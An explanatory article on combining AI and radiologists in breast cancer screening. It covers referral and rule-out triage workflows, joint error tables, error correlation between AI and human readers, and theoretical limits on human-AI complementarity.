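# Combining AI and Human Readers in Triage: When Different Errors Help and Shared Errors Limit the Gain

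## How AI and human readers divide a screening caseload

In a referral scheme, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and a human decides the rest. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from breast cancer screening, partly because screening services store the mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) along with the radiologists' decisions, and later diagnoses show which women had cancer. Researchers can therefore run an AI on old mammograms and compare its decisions with the radiologists' decisions and the later diagnoses.

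### From double reading to three AI workflows

Breast screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms to find cancers while treatment still works well. Most organised programmes in Europe use double reading. A first reader, usually a radiologist, looks at four images, two of each breast, and records whether the woman should come back. This takes about a minute. A second reader does the same, in many programmes without seeing the first reader's answer. If both find nothing suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, in a step called arbitration or consensus.

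Local rules for arbitration vary. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied two London centres. One sent only disagreements to arbitration (3.9% of exams), while the other arbitrated every exam that either reader wanted to recall (11.3%).

Recall means calling a woman back after screening for more images and, in some cases, a biopsy. Most recalled women turn out to be healthy. A cancer found through recall is called a screen-detected cancer. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen but before the next screen, often because the woman has felt a lump. Some interval cancers were visible on the mammogram, but the readers overlooked them. Others were hidden by dense tissue or grew later.

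An AI for mammography turns the four images in a screening exam into a single number, the AI score, which rises with the suspicion of cancer. Some products score from 0 to 1, others up to 10 or 100. Somebody must then choose a threshold, the score above which an exam counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in Aberdeen, where an AI flagged exams that two human readers had already passed, and humans then reviewed the flagged exams. At the threshold in live use, the extra review found 11 more cancers and raised recalls by 11.3%. A stricter threshold would have found 10 more and raised recalls by 9.3%.

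Rule-out triage needs one low threshold. The AI clears every exam that scores below it, and humans read the rest as before. This is appealing because readers spend nearly all their time on normal images. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) reports that more than 99% of screening exams show no cancer. If humans read their share exactly as they did before, rule-out triage cannot find any extra cancers, and it misses those that humans would have found in exams the AI clears. But it can spare some healthy women a recall when the AI clears an exam that a radiologist would have flagged.

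A referral scheme uses two score thresholds. The AI clears exams below the lower one, recalls women whose exams score above the upper one, and leaves the rest to a human. This can lower the number of cancers found, but it can also raise it, because the AI may recall women whose cancers a human would have missed. A milder version replaces the automatic recall with a warning, called a safety net, that appears only when the radiologist has called the exam normal but the AI scores it as very likely to show cancer.

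The third workflow replaces one of the two human readers with an AI that reads every exam independently. Human arbitrators settle disagreements. This halves the human reads before arbitration but increases arbitration, since an AI and a human usually disagree more often than two humans do. In the London study, arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283. The arbitrators also rejected 93 correct recalls by the AI, and 80 of the women affected were diagnosed only later, with an interval cancer or at the next screening round.

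In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) grouped 13 studies, totaling about a million exams, by workflow. The table below shows two simulations from their review, one Swedish (Dahlblom and colleagues) and one Danish (Lauritzen and colleagues), along with the London study. Each pair of figures gives double reading first, then the AI workflow.

| Workflow | Exams the AI decides alone | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled | Human reads before arbitration |
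| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-out triage (Dahlblom) | Low scores | 8.60 → 8.19 | 3.60% → 2.81% | −49% |
| Referral scheme (Lauritzen) | Low and high scores | 6.91 → 6.81 | 2.53% → 2.06% | −63% |
| AI as second reader (Warren) | None | 7.6 → 7.8 | 4.2% → 3.9% | −46% |

These rows do not support a ranking of the workflows, because the women, the AI systems and the thresholds all differ. Pooling the studies doesn't help much either. Across the triage studies, Sossavi and colleagues found that cancer detection was almost the same as with double reading (a ratio of 1.02), but each study had set its threshold to preserve detection, which partly explains the match.

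*AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) gives a fairer comparison. It simulated several arrangements on the same 249,402 Danish mammograms, each removing about half of the human reads. Double reading had found 6.03 cancers per 1,000 exams. Replacing the first reader with the AI made no real difference (6.09), but replacing the second reader, who tended to be more experienced, lowered the rate to 5.91. A referral scheme reached 6.14. Under every arrangement, the AI missed some cancers that the humans had found and caught others that had gone on to become interval cancers, so at least some of their mistakes were different. The gains may be overstated, because the simulation counts an interval cancer as detected whenever the AI would have recalled the woman, and nobody knows whether further tests at that time would have found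 a tumour.

### Why cancers and healthy women need separate counts

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader or system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people they clear. The control group of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 participants, provides realistic values. Radiologists in that group used standard double reading without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 73.8%, a specificity of 98.5% and 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women for that group.

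At these rates, if the interval cancers are the 26.2% that screening missed, about 67 of every 10,000 women have cancer. The readers recall about 50 of them and miss about 17. They also recall about 149 of the 9,933 women without cancer, so about 199 women come back for tests, and one in four of them has cancer.

Overall accuracy, the share of women whose mammograms are read correctly, is close to useless when the condition is this rare. Double reading is right about 9,834 women, or 98.3%. Marking every mammogram "normal" would be right about 9,933 women, or 99.3%, but would find no cancer at all. A change of one percentage point in specificity affects 99 healthy women, while the same change in sensitivity affects less than one cancer.

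Sensitivity depends on which cancers the researchers count. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) counted only screen-detected cancers, so double reading scores 100% by construction and the average single radiologist scores about 87%. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and also counted interval cancers and those found at the next round, and double reading scored 48.0%. MASAI's 73.8% lies between them. These gaps probably reflect differences in which cancers were counted much more than differences between the readers in these countries. Counting only screen-detected cancers also leaves out the 17 women in the example whom both radiologists missed, for whom an AI with different weaknesses would help most.

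The AUC, a common measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026), found an AUC of 0.928 with interval cancers included, and cites 0.928 and 0.921 for two other commercial systems. The researchers suspect that AI working alone may have reached a plateau, and that the remaining problem is how to combine it with radiologists. The AUC is little help with that problem, because two systems with the same AUC can behave quite differently at the thresholds a service uses, and because it doesn't show whether the AI and the radiologists make errors on the same women.

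### What counts as beating both

Complementarity means that the combined system is more accurate than either the AI or the human alone. Accuracy here has two parts, sensitivity and specificity, so complementarity is clearest when the combined system is better on at least one and no worse on the other, compared with the AI and with the human.

A gain in sensitivity or specificity is harder to interpret when the other falls, because moving the decision threshold has the same effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared Google's mammography AI with the first human reader on 115,973 British mammograms. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% against the reader's 43.7%, and a specificity of 94.3% against 95.2%. Per 10,000 women, that is about 18 more cancers found and nearly 90 more healthy women flagged. Many people would accept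 that trade-off, but it requires a judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional cancer found.

The result also depends on which human readers the scheme is compared with. Leibig and colleagues report complementarity for a simulated referral scheme, but the comparison was with a single radiologist's reading before the consensus meeting. Double reading is a higher standard, so a scheme that outperforms one radiologist may not outperform two.

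Many of the favorable results for AI in screening show that it can replace some human reading, which is a weaker finding than complementarity. In the London second-reader study, human reads fell by 46%, while sensitivity and specificity were non-inferior, meaning that the data ruled out a loss of more than five percentage points. This may be the most important result for a health service short of radiologists, but it doesn't require the AI and the human to have different strengths, since two readers who make identical mistakes can replace each other without changing accuracy.

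Another result weaker than complementarity is that humans improve with AI help but still perform worse than the AI alone. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cite an experiment in which radiologists' AUC rose from 0.87 unaided to 0.89 with an AI system. If the AI alone had scored 0.90, the radiologists would have gained from its advice, but leaving them out would still have been the most accurate policy. A claim of complementarity therefore also needs the AUC of the AI alone on the same cases.

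### The option to abstain

In the 1950s, long before medical AI, the engineer C. K. Chow asked when a machine that recognises printed characters should reject a character instead of guessing. He proposed a threshold on the probability of error. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a smaller penalty *t*. If the machine's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the machine should reject whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *t*. If the penalty for an error is ten times that for a rejection, the machine should reject whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. In screening, a missed cancer and a false recall carry different penalties, so a referral scheme needs separate thresholds for clearing and for recalling.

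Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection, which is reasonable if a clerk can read any smudged character that the machine cannot. It is less reasonable in screening, because the exams with mid-range AI scores may be the ones where a tumour barely differs from the tissue around it, and a radiologist may do no better than the AI on them. Under rule-out triage or a referral scheme, a cancer with a very low AI score never reaches a human, even if any radiologist would have seen it.

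A referral scheme outperforms both the AI alone and the humans alone only if the humans do better than the AI on the referred cases and the AI does better than the humans on the cases it keeps. This depends on whether the cases the AI is uncertain about are ones that humans get right, which a low overall error rate for either the AI or the humans does not guarantee.

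## Counting who is right when the other is wrong

To find out whether radiologists catch the cancers that an AI misses, researchers sort the exams that both have read into four groups: both right, only the AI right, only the human right, and neither right. The counts for the four groups form a joint error table. For screening, researchers need one table for women with cancer and another for healthy women.

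### A joint error table from real mammograms

The counts in both tables come from *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. Radiologists in San Francisco had read 114,229 screening mammograms in the ordinary way. The researchers then ran Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next year, on the same exams. In the table below, a Mirai score above 0.20 counts as a flag.

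| | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the radiologist right | Neither right | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women with cancer | 575 | 66 | 141 | 82 | 864 |
| Healthy women | 79,194 | 5,803 | 24,995 | 3,373 | 113,365 |

Overall, the AI was less accurate than the radiologists. It found 74.2% of the cancers, compared with the radiologists' 82.9%, and cleared 75.0% of the healthy women, compared with their 91.9%. But it flagged 66 cancers that the radiologists had missed and cleared 5,803 healthy women whom they had called back.

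The 82 shared misses are probably an undercount. A cancer that neither the AI nor the radiologists flagged enters the table only if doctors diagnosed it within 12 months of the exam, and some tumours are found later. The counts also depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, the AI flags 129 of the cancers that the radiologists missed instead of 66, but also 64% of the healthy women.

### The ceiling

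Imagine a referee who always picks the right answer when either the AI or the human has it. The accuracy of that referee is the ceiling. Write *b* for the share of cases that both get right, *a* for the share that only the AI gets right, and *h* for the share that only the human gets right. Then:

- the AI alone scores *b* + *a*
- the human alone scores *b* + *h*
- the ceiling is *b* + *a* + *h*, or 1 minus the share that neither gets right

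The ceiling is therefore *h* above the AI's accuracy and *a* above the human's. A perfect choice between them can improve on the better of the two by at most the smaller of these shares, which is *h* if the AI is better alone and *a* if the human is.

The ceiling for the San Francisco cancers is 782 of 864, or 90.5%, which is 66 more than the radiologists found. The AI found more cancers than the radiologists in a Korean study, *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, which covers 454 cancers in the opposite breast of women who had already had breast cancer. Both found 205 of them on the mammograms, only the AI found 66, only the radiologists found 38, and neither found 145. Combining the two could therefore add at most 38 cancers to those the AI found.

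The limiting share can be small in other fields too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found it to be 8.9% in a mix of question-answering and deception-detection tasks.

The ceiling assumes that the final answer is always one of the two original answers. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) illustrates this with 25 decisions, of which the AI gets 13 wrong and the human 15, including 5 that both get wrong. Choosing between their answers can correct at most 8 of the AI's errors. Correcting the other 5 requires some exchange between the human and the AI. For example, a radiologist who knows the patient's history might see which part of the image influenced the AI's answer and arrive at a diagnosis that neither had proposed. A referral scheme has no such exchange, so the ceiling holds as long as people read the referred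 cases as they would have read them anyway.

Recalling every San Francisco woman whom either the AI or the radiologist flagged would have reached the ceiling for cancers, finding all 782, but would have cleared only 69.9% of the healthy women. Recalling only those whom both flagged would have reached the ceiling for healthy women, clearing 97.0%, but would have found only 66.6% of the cancers. To get near both ceilings at once, a scheme's designers need some sign of whether the AI or the radiologist is more likely to be right on each exam.

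### What shared misses do to 100 cancers

In an example with 100 cancers, the AI finds 84 and the human finds 86. If their errors are unrelated, the human misses 14% of the 16 cancers that the AI misses, which is about 2. If they instead share 9 misses, perhaps because some tumours barely show on an X-ray, the human finds 7 cancers that the AI misses, and the AI finds 5 that the human misses.

| | Unrelated errors | 9 shared misses |
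| --- | --- | --- |
| Both find | 72 | 79 |
| Only the AI finds | 12 | 5 |
| Only the human finds | 14 | 7 |
| Neither finds | 2 | 9 |
| Ceiling | 98 | 91 |

The AI's performance is the same in both columns, and so is the human's, but the possible gain over the human alone falls from 12 cancers to 5.

Error correlation, or phi, expresses this overlap as one number. It takes the share of cases that both get wrong, subtracts the share expected from unrelated errors, and divides by a term that makes the result 1 when the errors fall on exactly the same cases:

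φ = (0.09 − 0.16 × 0.14) / √(0.16 × 0.84 × 0.14 × 0.86) ≈ 0.53

Phi is zero when the errors are unrelated, because the numerator is zero. The same calculation gives about 0.31 for the San Francisco cancers and 0.54 for the Korean ones, so 0.53 is plausible.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use this relation in reverse to calculate the shared errors from phi. In the 100-cancer example, a phi of 0.3 would mean about 6 shared misses and a ceiling of 94. They also derive a threshold for phi above which, they argue, no rule based on the two answers and the confidence behind them can beat both parties. That threshold is not safe to use for screening. Its simple formula is accurate only when both parties are right about half the time. At 80% accuracy it gives 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. In their illustration, two radiologists who are each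 75% accurate, with a phi of 0.80, supposedly cannot improve by combining their answers. The ceiling for that pair is still about 79%, so any impossibility must come from the model's assumptions about confidence.

### Which cases go to whom

A referral scheme may fall far short of a high ceiling. Suppose the human misses 14% of every kind of cancer and the AI misses 16%, both purely by chance. The ceiling is 98%. But whichever cancers the scheme refers, the human finds 86% of them and the AI finds 84% of the rest, so the scheme finds between 84% and 86% overall. A scheme can only gain by splitting the caseload into groups in which the two parties' relative accuracy differs.

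Let *r* be the share of cases that the scheme refers. Its accuracy is *r* times the human's accuracy on the referred cases, plus (1 − *r*) times the AI's accuracy on the AI-decided cases. On the AI-decided cases the scheme gives the same answers as the AI alone, so those cases cancel out of that comparison. The referred cases cancel out of the comparison with the human. What remains is:

- scheme minus AI alone = *r* × (human accuracy − AI accuracy, on the referred cases)
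- scheme minus human alone = (1 − *r*) × (AI accuracy − human accuracy, on the AI-decided cases)

Complementarity requires both differences to be positive. This condition does not depend on how the referral rule works, but it assumes that people read the referred cases as accurately as they would have within the full caseload.

The next table applies this to the 100 cancers with 9 shared misses. It uses an invented split in which the AI clears 5 of the cancers, recalls 60, and refers 35.

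| | AI clears | Human decides | AI recalls | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both would find | 0 | 22 | 57 | 79 |
| Only the AI would find | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Only the human would find | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Neither would find | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 35 | 60 | 100 |

The scheme finds 87 cancers. The AI recalls 60 of the 65 it decides, and the human finds 27 of the 35 left to them. The AI working alone, with a single threshold somewhere in the middle band, would have found 24 of those 35, for a total of 84. The human working alone would have found 59 of the AI's 65, for a total of 86. The scheme finds 3 more cancers than the AI alone and 1 more than the human alone. It falls 4 short of the ceiling because the AI clears 2 cancers that the human would have found and the human misses 2 that the AI would have found.

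The human finds only 77% of the referred cancers here, well below the 86% for the whole caseload. Referral still increases detection, because the AI would have found only 69% of these cancers.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, generalize these conditions to cases where a human may also give partial weight to an algorithm's answer. They divide the caseload into groups of similar cases and prove that the combination cannot beat both parties if one is at least as accurate as the other in every group. To show that a combination beats both, it is enough to show that it beats whichever is more accurate alone.

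They also prove that a gain is possible when both parties struggle with the same cases. In their example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease in two equally common types of patient. The doctor is off by 1.48 grades on the first type and 0.02 on the second, and the algorithm by 0.53 and 0.47, so both do worse on the first type. On average, the algorithm is off by 0.50 grades and the doctor by 0.75. If the algorithm graded the first type and the doctor the second, the average error would be 0.275. The gain depends on how the gap between the two parties' errors changes from group to group, and that gap can be large even in a group that is hard for both.

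### Shared misses in rule-out triage

If people read the remaining exams as before, rule-out triage can't raise sensitivity or lower specificity, because clearing an exam is wrong whenever the woman has cancer and right whenever she is healthy. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about simulations that reuse old human readings. Most of the researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices. They worry that the two measures are almost bound to move in opposite directions, which makes the comparison between reading with and without the device ambiguous.

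Triage loses sensitivity when the AI clears cancers that the human would have caught. Suppose the AI clears 5 of 100 cancers. If the human would have caught 86% of those 5, the same rate as for the other cancers, triage loses about 4.3 cancers. If the cleared cancers are harder than average and the human would have caught only 40% of them, it loses 2. Overlap between the AI's misses and the human's therefore reduces the number of cancers lost when the AI clears exams, although it also lowers the ceiling on what combining the two can gain.

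In the San Francisco data, the AI cleared 75% of all exams at the 0.20 threshold, including 223 with cancer. The radiologists had found 63% of these cancers, compared with 83% of all cancers, so triage would lose 141 cancers that they had caught. If the errors had been unrelated, the loss would have been about 185. Counting all 223 would overstate the loss even more, because the radiologists missed 82 of them anyway.

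To weigh lost cancers against avoided false alarms, Fan and colleagues value finding one cancer as much as correctly clearing 162 healthy women. Earlier researchers inferred this ratio from how American radiologists trade off the two errors. Fan's team applied it to a US simulation by Yala and colleagues, in which an AI cleared 19.3% of 26,540 mammograms. Sensitivity fell from 90.6% to 90.1%, while specificity rose from 93.5% to 94.2%. About one cancer was lost and 180 false alarms were avoided, which is close to break-even, and the team found no significant improvement. In a Norwegian simulation by Larsen and colleagues, clearing 30%, 50% and 70% of women lowered the cancers found per 1,000 from 6.1 to 6.0, 5.8 and 5.3, and lowered recalls from 3.2% to 2.6%, 2.1% and 1.2%. The expected value of screening in this simulation fell as the AI cleared more exams.

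All these figures depend on radiologists reading the remaining exams as before. They might read them better, since the list is shorter and contains a higher share of cancers. The San Francisco researchers calculated what would happen if radiologists found 30% of the cancers they had previously missed among the exams the AI did not clear. At the 0.05 threshold, which clears 36% of exams, that would more than make up for the 30 cancers lost. But the 30% is hypothetical, and the researchers say the true rate is unknown.

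If human reading stays the same, extra cancers can be found only through automatic recall or a safety net. In the three-group example, automatic recall finds 3 cancers that the human would have missed, and automatic clearing loses 2 that the human would have found, for a net gain of 1. If the errors were unrelated, the same groups would give about 8.4 gained and 4.3 lost, for a net gain of about 4. In a referral scheme with automatic recall, shared misses therefore reduce both the gains and the losses, and in this example they reduce the gains more. Healthy women need a separate calculation, because automatic recall also brings back some whom the human would have cleared.

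### What well-calibrated confidence cannot guarantee

If the AI and the human can each put a calibrated probability on every case, following whichever is more confident seems bound to help. If it did, a scheme's designers could rely on confidence and skip the joint error table.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that any fixed rule for turning the human's and the AI's probabilities into a yes or a no will in some settings be less accurate than the worse of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same party. Such rules, called collaboration strategies, include averaging the probabilities, following the more confident party, and letting the AI decide whenever its own probability is extreme. The theorem assumes that both parties are calibrated, meaning that of the cases to which a party gives an 80% probability of cancer,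 80% do have cancer. Each party alone answers "cancer" when its probability is above 50%. Accuracy is the share of right answers, with misses and false alarms counting equally.

For any proposed rule, the proof constructs a setting in which that rule fails. The following small example, with 22 patients, uses the same method against the rule "follow the more confident party".

| Patients | Truth | AI's probability of cancer | Human's probability of cancer | Who is wrong | More confident party |
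| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Healthy | 80% | 33% | AI | Wrong |
| 8 | Cancer | 80% | 100% | Nobody | Right |
| 1 | Cancer | 100% | 33% | Human | Right |
| 2 | Healthy | 33% | 80% | Human | Wrong |
| 8 | Cancer | 100% | 80% | Nobody | Right |
| 1 | Cancer | 33% | 100% | AI | Right |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the AI gives 80% to ten patients, eight of whom have cancer, and 33% to three patients, one of whom does. Each party makes 3 errors, but the rule makes 4, as does averaging the two probabilities. This happens because a probability that is accurate overall may not be accurate once the other party's opinion is known. The AI's 80% is an average over ten patients, and neither of the two whom the human thinks are probably healthy has cancer.

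Something similar happens in the San Francisco data. Among women with a Mirai score of 0.05 or less, only 0.12% had cancer. But of the 2,474 women in that group whom the radiologists had recalled, 30 had cancer, or 1.2%, which is ten times the rate for the whole group. An AI that clears an exam before anyone reads it cannot take the radiologist's opinion into account.

The theorem has one exception. If a calibrated party is completely certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1, nothing the other party knows can change the answer. One party can therefore safely decide everything except "obvious" errors that the other is certain about. Very high confidence isn't enough for this guarantee, and the 49 cancers among those 41,127 low-scoring exams show that a low score falls short of certainty.

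A referral scheme can still beat both parties, but calibrated probabilities alone don't guarantee it. According to Peng and colleagues, a guarantee could come from knowing that the errors are independent, or from data on both parties' answers for the same past cases and the truth in each. Independence is hard to ensure when a radiologist and an AI look at the same image, so in practice this is an argument for collecting the joint data. The theorem applies only to a measure that counts all errors equally, which is a poor fit for screening, and the paper leaves the question open for most other measures.

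Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who can compare the AI's estimates with their own but isn't sure how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. If the errors of the person and the AI are unrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI's estimates have at least some minimum covariance with the truth, the person can give the AI a small weight and be certain of doing better than without it. If the errors are positively correlated, this guarantee holds only when their covariance is smaller than that minimum multiplied by the share of the variation in the person's own estimates that is noise. The more the errors overlap, the more closely the AI has to track the truth or the noisier the person's estimates have to be. The result doesn't establish complementarity, because it compares the combination with the human alone and not with the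 AI alone. In the forecasting and social science data that Byun and Wilder examined, the errors of people and language models were positively correlated.

### When clinicians see both answers

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, deal with a different arrangement, in which a human and an AI both judge every case and somebody combines the two judgements into a final answer. Nobody delegates anything. The paper defines two conditions:

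- Human Correction: when the final answer follows the human against the AI, the human is right more often than the AI.
- Algorithmic Correction: when the final answer follows the AI against the human, the AI is right more often than the human.

If the final answer is always the shared one when the AI and the human agree, then the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for the final answers to beat both parties. This follows from counting correct answers. The final answers beat the AI by the number of disagreements rightly settled in the human's favour, minus the number wrongly settled that way. They beat the unaided human by the same difference for disagreements settled in the AI's favour.

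A further theorem drops the assumption about shared answers. To beat both parties, each of the two differences must then exceed a penalty, which is the number of cases where both parties were right and the final answer was wrong, minus the number where both were wrong and the final answer was right. This condition is a rearranged definition of beating both parties, so it holds for any data. It is useful mainly for finding where a combination fails.

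Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, then gave a final one. The AI was simulated in all the datasets except those for spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions. In the last two columns, the first number is the count of cases where the clinicians' choice was right, and the second is the count where it was wrong.

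| Task | Clinicians at first | AI alone | Final answer | Kept own answer against the AI | Switched to the AI's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
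| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

In three datasets, the final answers were more accurate than those of either the clinicians or the AI alone, and in all three the clinicians had initially been more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was initially more accurate, and Human Correction failed. The paper calls this a "dominance trap", in which clinicians become less likely to correct an AI that is much more accurate than they are, partly because they come to rely on it too much.

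The counts don't fit that explanation well. Across the four failures, clinicians switched to the right answer in only 34% of the 2,016 cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. They kept the right answer in 86% of the 1,188 cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. This looks more like too little reliance on the AI than too much. Also, no one varied the AI's accuracy within a dataset, so the seven cases can't show that a lead for the AI causes anything.

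The final answers can be much less accurate than they would be if the correct reader were always followed. On the knee scans, the AI, the radiologist or both were right in 95% of cases, but the final answers were right in 77%, below the AI's 80% on its own.

For a referral scheme, the arithmetic of the two corrections reduces to the two-part condition. The final answer follows the human on the referred cases, so Human Correction means that the human does better than the AI on those cases, and Algorithmic Correction means that the AI does better than the human on the cases it decides. But the clinicians in these datasets could look at each disagreement and judge who was right, whereas a referral rule assigns the case before any human has read it and may never reveal a disagreement. The seven datasets are therefore more relevant to a safety net, where a radiologist has to decide whether to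 accept the AI's warning, than to choosing which cases to refer.

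## Measuring how many cancers both miss

The number of shared misses is the hardest count to obtain in a joint error table, and many studies have no figure for it. In those that do, the figure depends heavily on what the researchers accept as a cancer found by the AI.

### Why the same cancers escape both

Some cancers leave little or no trace on a mammogram. Dense tissue hides some of them, and others grow later. According to *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, still others grow in patterns that show only faintly. In *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), at least three radiologists reviewed the last "normal" mammograms of 148 American women who were found to have breast cancer less than a year later. They judged 24% of the cancers to be occult, meaning that mammography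 did not show them, and another 6% to be true interval cancers, which had not yet become visible. A radiologist and an AI that both depend on the mammogram will both miss most of these cancers.

However, a cancer is called "occult" when radiologists can't see it, and software may still detect fainter signs. *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* describes 40 such cancers that an AI flagged, all but one of them in dense breasts. An AI also flags some healthy women, so it would flag some occult cancers by chance.

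Cancers that do show on the image can still be hard for both the AI and the radiologist to detect. *Radiomic analysis of cohort-specific diagnostic errors in reading dense mammograms* compared radiologists from two parts of the world who read the same dense mammograms. Those from the same region tended to make similar errors whatever their experience, and a model could predict the errors from the texture of the image. An AI works from the same texture, so it may well make the same errors.

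Training probably adds to the overlap in missed cancers. An AI for mammography learns from labelled examples, and the label "cancer" normally comes from a biopsy. Many of those biopsies were done because a radiologist saw something suspicious, so the examples include too many cancers that humans notice and too few that they miss. Developers can correct for this by adding older mammograms on which radiologists missed a cancer. Transpara, a widely used commercial system, learned from more than 200,000 mammograms that included such misses, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026). The manufacturer keeps the details private, so it is hard to say how far this corrects the imbalance.

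### Shared difficulty as a covariance

The mathematics of shared difficulty comes from software engineering. One way to make critical software safer is to have several teams write versions of the same program independently and decide each output by a vote among them. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that such versions usually still tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a share θ(*x*) of all the versions programmers might write would fail on input *x*. Two versions picked at random then both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the rate of joint failure is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. The variance is the excess over the rate expected if errors were unrelated, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

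Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, carried the idea over to mammography. Let *u*(*x*) be the probability that the AI misses cancer *x*, and *v*(*x*) the probability that the human misses it. If neither sees the other's answer, both miss that cancer with probability *u*(*x*) × *v*(*x*). The average over all cancers is:

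share that both miss = (average of *u* × average of *v*) + covariance of *u* and *v*

The covariance is positive when the AI and the human tend to have high miss rates on the same cancers, and negative when the cancers that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. It can be negative for an AI and a human, but not for two program versions from one pool of programmers, because in that case the covariance is a variance, which cannot be negative.

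Researchers can't measure a miss rate for a single cancer, so they would have to group similar cancers. The table below shows such groups with invented numbers.

| | Share of cancers | AI misses | Human misses | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy cancers | 80% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard cancers | 20% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| All cancers | 100% | 16% | 14% | 6.2% |

Multiplying the two average miss rates gives 2.2%. The covariance adds 4.0 percentage points, so the rate of shared misses is almost three times that product, even though the errors are unrelated within each group. The covariance is also the numerator of phi, which is 0.31 here, about the same as for the San Francisco cancers.

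Now suppose a different AI misses 19% of the easy cancers and only 4% of the hard ones. It still misses 16% overall, the same as the first AI. But only 1.2% of the cancers are missed by both this AI and the human, so it is much more useful when paired with the human.

Strigini and colleagues similarly illustrate how improving a tool that marks suspicious spots for a radiologist can help more on difficult cancers than on easy ones. In their example, cutting the tool's misses tenfold on easy cancers, which are 90% of the total, lowers the radiologist's miss rate from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowers it to 17.1%.

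They doubted that anyone could easily estimate the covariance, or that the simple formula holds once a radiologist has seen the tool's marks. The second doubt matters less for a referral scheme in which the human reads without seeing the AI's score.

### A direct measurement from 2005

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, filled all four cells for an early tool of this kind. In a UK trial, 50 experienced readers judged the same 60 cancers without the tool's marks. The readers made 2,994 usable decisions:

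| | Tool marked the cancer | Tool missed the cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader recalled | 1,932 | 321 |
| Reader did not recall | 314 | 427 |

The tool and the reader both missed the cancer in 14.3% of decisions. If their errors were unrelated, the figure would have been 6.2%. The correlation between their errors (phi) is about 0.43. This evidence is limited because the 2,994 decisions cover only 60 cancers, each appearing about 50 times, and the tool missed only about 15 of them. The software also predates the neural networks that services use now.

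A follow-up by the same team helps to separate hard-to-see cancers from invisible ones. The researchers chose 30 new cancers, most of which the tool had missed, then dropped six that experienced readers thought were probably invisible. Nineteen readers, again working without the tool, missed 10% of the remaining cancers that the tool had marked correctly, 33% of those where it had marked only the wrong place, and 46% of those where it had marked nothing. Invisible cancers therefore can't explain the whole overlap between the tool's misses and the readers' misses.

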